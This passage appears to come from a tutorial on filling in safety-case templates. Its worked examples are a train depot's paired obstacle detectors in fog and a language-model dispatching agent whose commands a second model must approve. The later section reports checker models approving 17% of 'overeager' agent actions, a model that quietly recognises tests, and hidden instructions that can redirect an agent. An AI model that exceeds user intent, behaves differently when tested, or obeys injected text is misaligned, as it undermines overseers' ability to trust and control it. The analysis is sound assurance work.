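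If the operator changed "in all weather" to "except in thick fog", the goal would be easy to support, but the train would still run in fog. SCSC warns reviewers about claims with too narrow a context, such as "The system is safe on Tuesdays". Better detectors would solve the problem, but each supplier would have to reduce its detector's miss rate in fog from 9% to about 3.2%.

### Stopping the train in fog

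The operator instead fits a visibility meter that stops the train in thick fog, and fills in the stopping goal:

- Stopping goal: The visibility meter stops the train for at least 9 in 10 of the obstacles in thick fog.
  - Context: Thick fog means that a person cannot see a marker post 50 metres away.
  - Assumption: A and B do no worse in the fog that the meter misses than in the fog it catches.
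  - Evidence: A winter's comparison of the meter with staff observations of the marker posts
  - Defeater: Fog may lie in a hollow ahead of the train, beyond the meter's range.

If an obstacle in front of a train that has stopped for fog does not count as a miss, the joint miss rate is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.0901² + 0.99 × 0.0001² ≈ 0.0000081,

or about 0.81 in 100,000, which meets the limit.

In the template for safety monitors by Bloomfield and colleagues, the meter would be an environmental guard and stopping the train would be its recovery action. A monitor that checked the detectors' reports would not have the same effect, because the depot's problem is obstacles that neither detector reports, and the monitor would have nothing to check. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) describes a monitor of this kind for a shunting train. It confirms the signs the AI has recognised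 and leaves signs the AI overlooks to other measures.

If obstacles are spread evenly over time, the train loses about 0.9% of its running time to stops in fog, plus whatever the meter's false alarms add. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) simulates an AI-driven train that stops if it detects no signal where it expects one. The study also recorded how far the train travelled, because a train that never moves is safe but useless. Adding a second safety mechanism to the first made the results worse, so the depot's operator should test the meter and both detectors together on the train.

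### Why the claim should not limit the ratio

The repair makes joint misses ten times rarer, but it also raises the coincident-failure ratio.

| | Without the meter | With the meter |
|---|---|---|
| Misses by each detector | 100 in 100,000 | 19 in 100,000 |
| Joint misses expected under independence | 0.1 in 100,000 | 0.0036 in 100,000 |
| Actual joint misses | 8.1 in 100,000 | 0.81 in 100,000 |
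| Coincident-failure ratio | 81 | About 227 |

With the meter, each detector's miss rate falls by a factor of about 5, so the joint miss rate expected under independence falls by a factor of about 28. Actual joint misses fall by a factor of 10, so the ratio of actual to expected joint misses rises. If a safety case required a ratio below 100, the pair would have passed without the meter but failed with it.

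Making a detector worse can also improve the ratio. Suppose that, after the repair, B's miss rate in ordinary conditions rises from 0.01% to 1%. The ratio drops from 227 to about 5, even though joint misses increase from 0.81 to 0.91 in 100,000. The ratio is useful for checking whether two components share weaknesses, but the claim should limit the joint misses themselves.

### When to withdraw the repaired case

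SCSC suggests that reviewers ask how easily a change in the evidence would overturn a claim. The repaired case has little margin. The joint rate would exceed the limit if the meter caught 87% of foggy obstacles instead of 90%, or if the share of obstacles in fog rose from 1% to 1.3%.

The operator can use these figures to set a trigger for the gradual change in weather that the first version missed. Under the case's assumptions, the joint limit holds as long as no more than about 1.2 in every 1,000 obstacles the train meets are in fog that the meter did not detect. Staff can estimate this share from the marker posts, and the operator can withdraw the case if it rises above that.

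Joint misses alone would reveal a problem too slowly. If the meter broke without anyone noticing, the joint rate would return to 8.1 in 100,000. At 100 obstacles a day, the first joint miss would come after four months on average, and it might involve a person. Every joint miss should still lead the operator to withdraw the case. The operator would then withdraw a sound case in about one year in four, which is reasonable when the alternative is to keep running after a possible collision.

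If the model runs on a supplier's servers, there is no file to hash, so the withdrawal goal would need either regular test requests or a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of updates.

### What the repaired case still assumes

The joint goal assumes that the detectors' misses are independent within fog, and the claim allows very little error in that assumption. B misses 9% of all obstacles in fog. If it misses more than about 11% of the obstacles that A misses there, the joint rate exceeds the limit. If both detectors miss the same obstacles in fog, the rate is 9 in 100,000 even with the meter. Some overlap is likely, because some obstacles in fog are harder to detect than others.

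The operator could measure joint misses in artificial fog, but the trial would need about 16,000 obstacles to have an 80% chance of succeeding, because the calculated rate of 0.81% is so close to the 1% maximum. A better meter would be more practical. If it caught 99% of obstacles in fog, the pair would meet its limit even if both detectors missed exactly the same ones.

Ordinary conditions present a different problem. Suppose the fog figure is exactly right and uses up 0.81 of the 1 joint miss allowed in 100,000. The remaining 0.19 has to cover the 99% of obstacles that appear in ordinary conditions, so the joint rate there can be at most about 0.19 in 100,000. By the failure-free rule, a direct test would require

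3 / 0.0000019 ≈ 1.6 million

obstacles without a joint miss. At 100 obstacles a day, that would take more than 40 years. The case therefore relies on independence in ordinary conditions, with no direct test of it.

The claim has more margin in ordinary conditions than in fog. Independence implies only 0.001 joint misses in 100,000, so the real rate could be 190 times as high without making the claim false. But a rare shared gap would use up that margin. If both detectors always miss grey tarpaulins, more than about one grey tarpaulin at the depot every 14 years would make the claim false.

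A trial cannot rule out something so rare. The operator could look for shared gaps by placing unusual objects on the track, or add a conventional scanner to detect anything that stands above the rails. Otherwise, the reviewer has to decide whether to accept independence as an assumption.

### A published case for freight trains

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, make a similar argument for freight trains that run without staff at up to 120 kilometres per hour. Each detection module has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. Bad weather is a common cause of failure that the designers cannot remove. They expect at least one channel to detect that its camera is sending identical shapeless images (fog) or white noise (snow) and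 trigger an emergency stop. They claim independence only for the remaining conditions.

They also propose testing that independence. An algorithm identifies the pixels essential to each channel's answer, and a standard statistical test, the χ² test, checks whether the two sets are related. If they are, engineers retrain the network or change its structure.

This is weak evidence about joint misses. Two good channels should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so the test could find that they are related even when both work well. Two channels could also rely on different parts of an image and both miss a tarpaulin. Gleirscher and colleagues still take a positive result as grounds for multiplying the channels' miss rates.

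In the worked example, each channel is assumed to miss 4% of obstacles, so both miss 0.16%. With two obstacles or spells of degraded input a day, one module would fail about 1.3 times in 10,000 hours, far above the tolerable rate of once in 10 million hours. The design therefore combines three modules, and the train brakes unless all three report a clear track. Cubing 0.16% and applying the same two events a day gives a hazard rate of about 3.4 failures in 10 billion hours, roughly 300 times better than required.

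That margin depends on independence between three modules that all use cameras. The system exceeds the tolerable rate if, when one module fails, the other two also fail in more than about 1 in 1,300 cases. Gleirscher and colleagues require the three to be independent, with different training and different image software, but give no measured rate of joint failure.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) is more cautious about this step. It accepts that engineers can test less by giving each channel its own target, but only if they analyse whether the channels are independent or include the dependence in the statistics. One option is a beta-binomial model, which allows sensors' errors to be correlated. The depot's operator would still need data on joint misses to estimate the correlation.

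### A language-model agent checked by a second model

The template also works for the agent that dispatches the depot's trains if a second language model must approve its commands, but most of the blanks need different entries.

| Blank | Entry for the agent and its checker |
|---|---|
| Demand | A request to move a train |
| Joint miss | The agent issues a dangerous command and the checker approves it |
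| Version and settings | For both models: the model and its settings, prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment |
| Channel limit for the checker | The largest share of the agent's own dangerous commands that it may approve |
| Condition detector | A gate that blocks any command to enter an occupied track |
| Safe state | The command waits for a person |
| Withdrawal triggers | A change to any item in the version entry, for either model |

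The list of versions and settings comes from *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026), which points out that changing any one of them may change what the agent does. The entry should also state what the checker sees, because a checker that reads the agent's reasoning may be persuaded by it.

The limit on how often the checker misses errors has to apply to the agent's own mistakes, since a model may be good at finding errors in general and still miss the ones this agent makes. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which model-based classifiers approve the agent's actions. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, Anthropic's own tests found that the full system let through 17% of real "overeager" actions, meaning those that went beyond what the user intended, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. If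 the dispatching agent issued 1 dangerous command in 1,000 requests and its checker also missed 17% of those commands, a dangerous command would get past the checker in 17 of every 100,000 requests.

Using a different model as the checker may help, but probably not enough. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that one model had written. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%, which still left more than two-fifths undetected. This mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest of the other models, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one.

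More checks cannot find errors that the checker never catches. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) derives the resulting limit. Let p₀ be the share of the agent's commands that are safe, and u the share of its errors that no check of this kind will ever catch. However many checks the operator adds, the share of approved commands that are safe cannot exceed

p₀ / [p₀ + (1 − p₀)u].

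If the agent is wrong once in 1,000 requests and the checker misses a tenth of those errors, about 10 approved commands in 100,000 will still be dangerous. The paper cites a study of 14 open models in which models missed, on average, 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work, although they caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

This version relies mostly on the gate, just as the detectors rely mostly on the visibility meter. The gate works only if every relevant command passes through it and its information is current. With a checker that misses 17%, the gate would have to block at least 94% of the agent's dangerous commands to reach a joint limit of 1 in 100,000. This assumes the checker does equally well on the commands the gate lets through, which may be harder to judge. The gate also can't make the agent act, so it could stop a train from entering an occupied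 track but could not order a train to leave one.

Testing is easier here than for the detectors. The 300,000 requests needed to support the joint limit directly would take years in the depot, but simulated requests can run in parallel, so the operator may not need to assume independence. The match goal then becomes the weakest part of the argument.

Simulated requests may differ from those staff will send, and Huang notes that a published set of test runs does not by itself specify how often each kind of request will occur in use. The models may also notice the simulation. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, so reading the agent's messages would reveal few such cases. An attacker can also hide instructions in text the agent reads, which worries Willison, a software developer,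 more than accidents do. A bound on the failure rate does not cover such attacks, because someone who finds wording that works can use it repeatedly.

Records from real use avoid some of these problems, but their value as evidence depends on how they were selected. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* examined real sessions from May and June 2026, but only those the company's safety system had flagged, and a model graded the harm. The sample would not include harmful actions that the safety system missed.

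The operator should score dangerous commands against the record of occupied tracks instead of asking a third model. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) warns that some guarantees for chains of models limit only how far the result departs from another model's answer, which may be wrong. Agreement between two checks that learned from the same labels is also not independent confirmation. In Huang's analysis of 456 customer-service runs, a monitor and the benchmark's scoring both flagged 161 runs, compared with the 93 expected if they were independent, because the monitor had learned from the benchmark's labels.

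### Checks for anyone filling in the template

- Write "not used" beside every optional branch that the case leaves out.
- Limit the rate of joint failures, and report the coincident-failure ratio separately.
- Recalculate the joint rate as if both components always failed together in the worst condition. If the result breaks the limit, find evidence about that condition.
- Work out how rare a shared blind spot would have to be for the claim to hold, and express the answer in years or requests.
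- Beside each assumption, name the evidence that could replace it and explain why nobody has collected it.
- Attach each defeater to the element it attacks. SCSC warns that people often challenge sound evidence when the real problem is the conclusion someone has drawn from it.
- Make sure that at least one trigger would withdraw the case before the first joint failure.
- Ask someone outside the team to open every file that the evidence lines cite.
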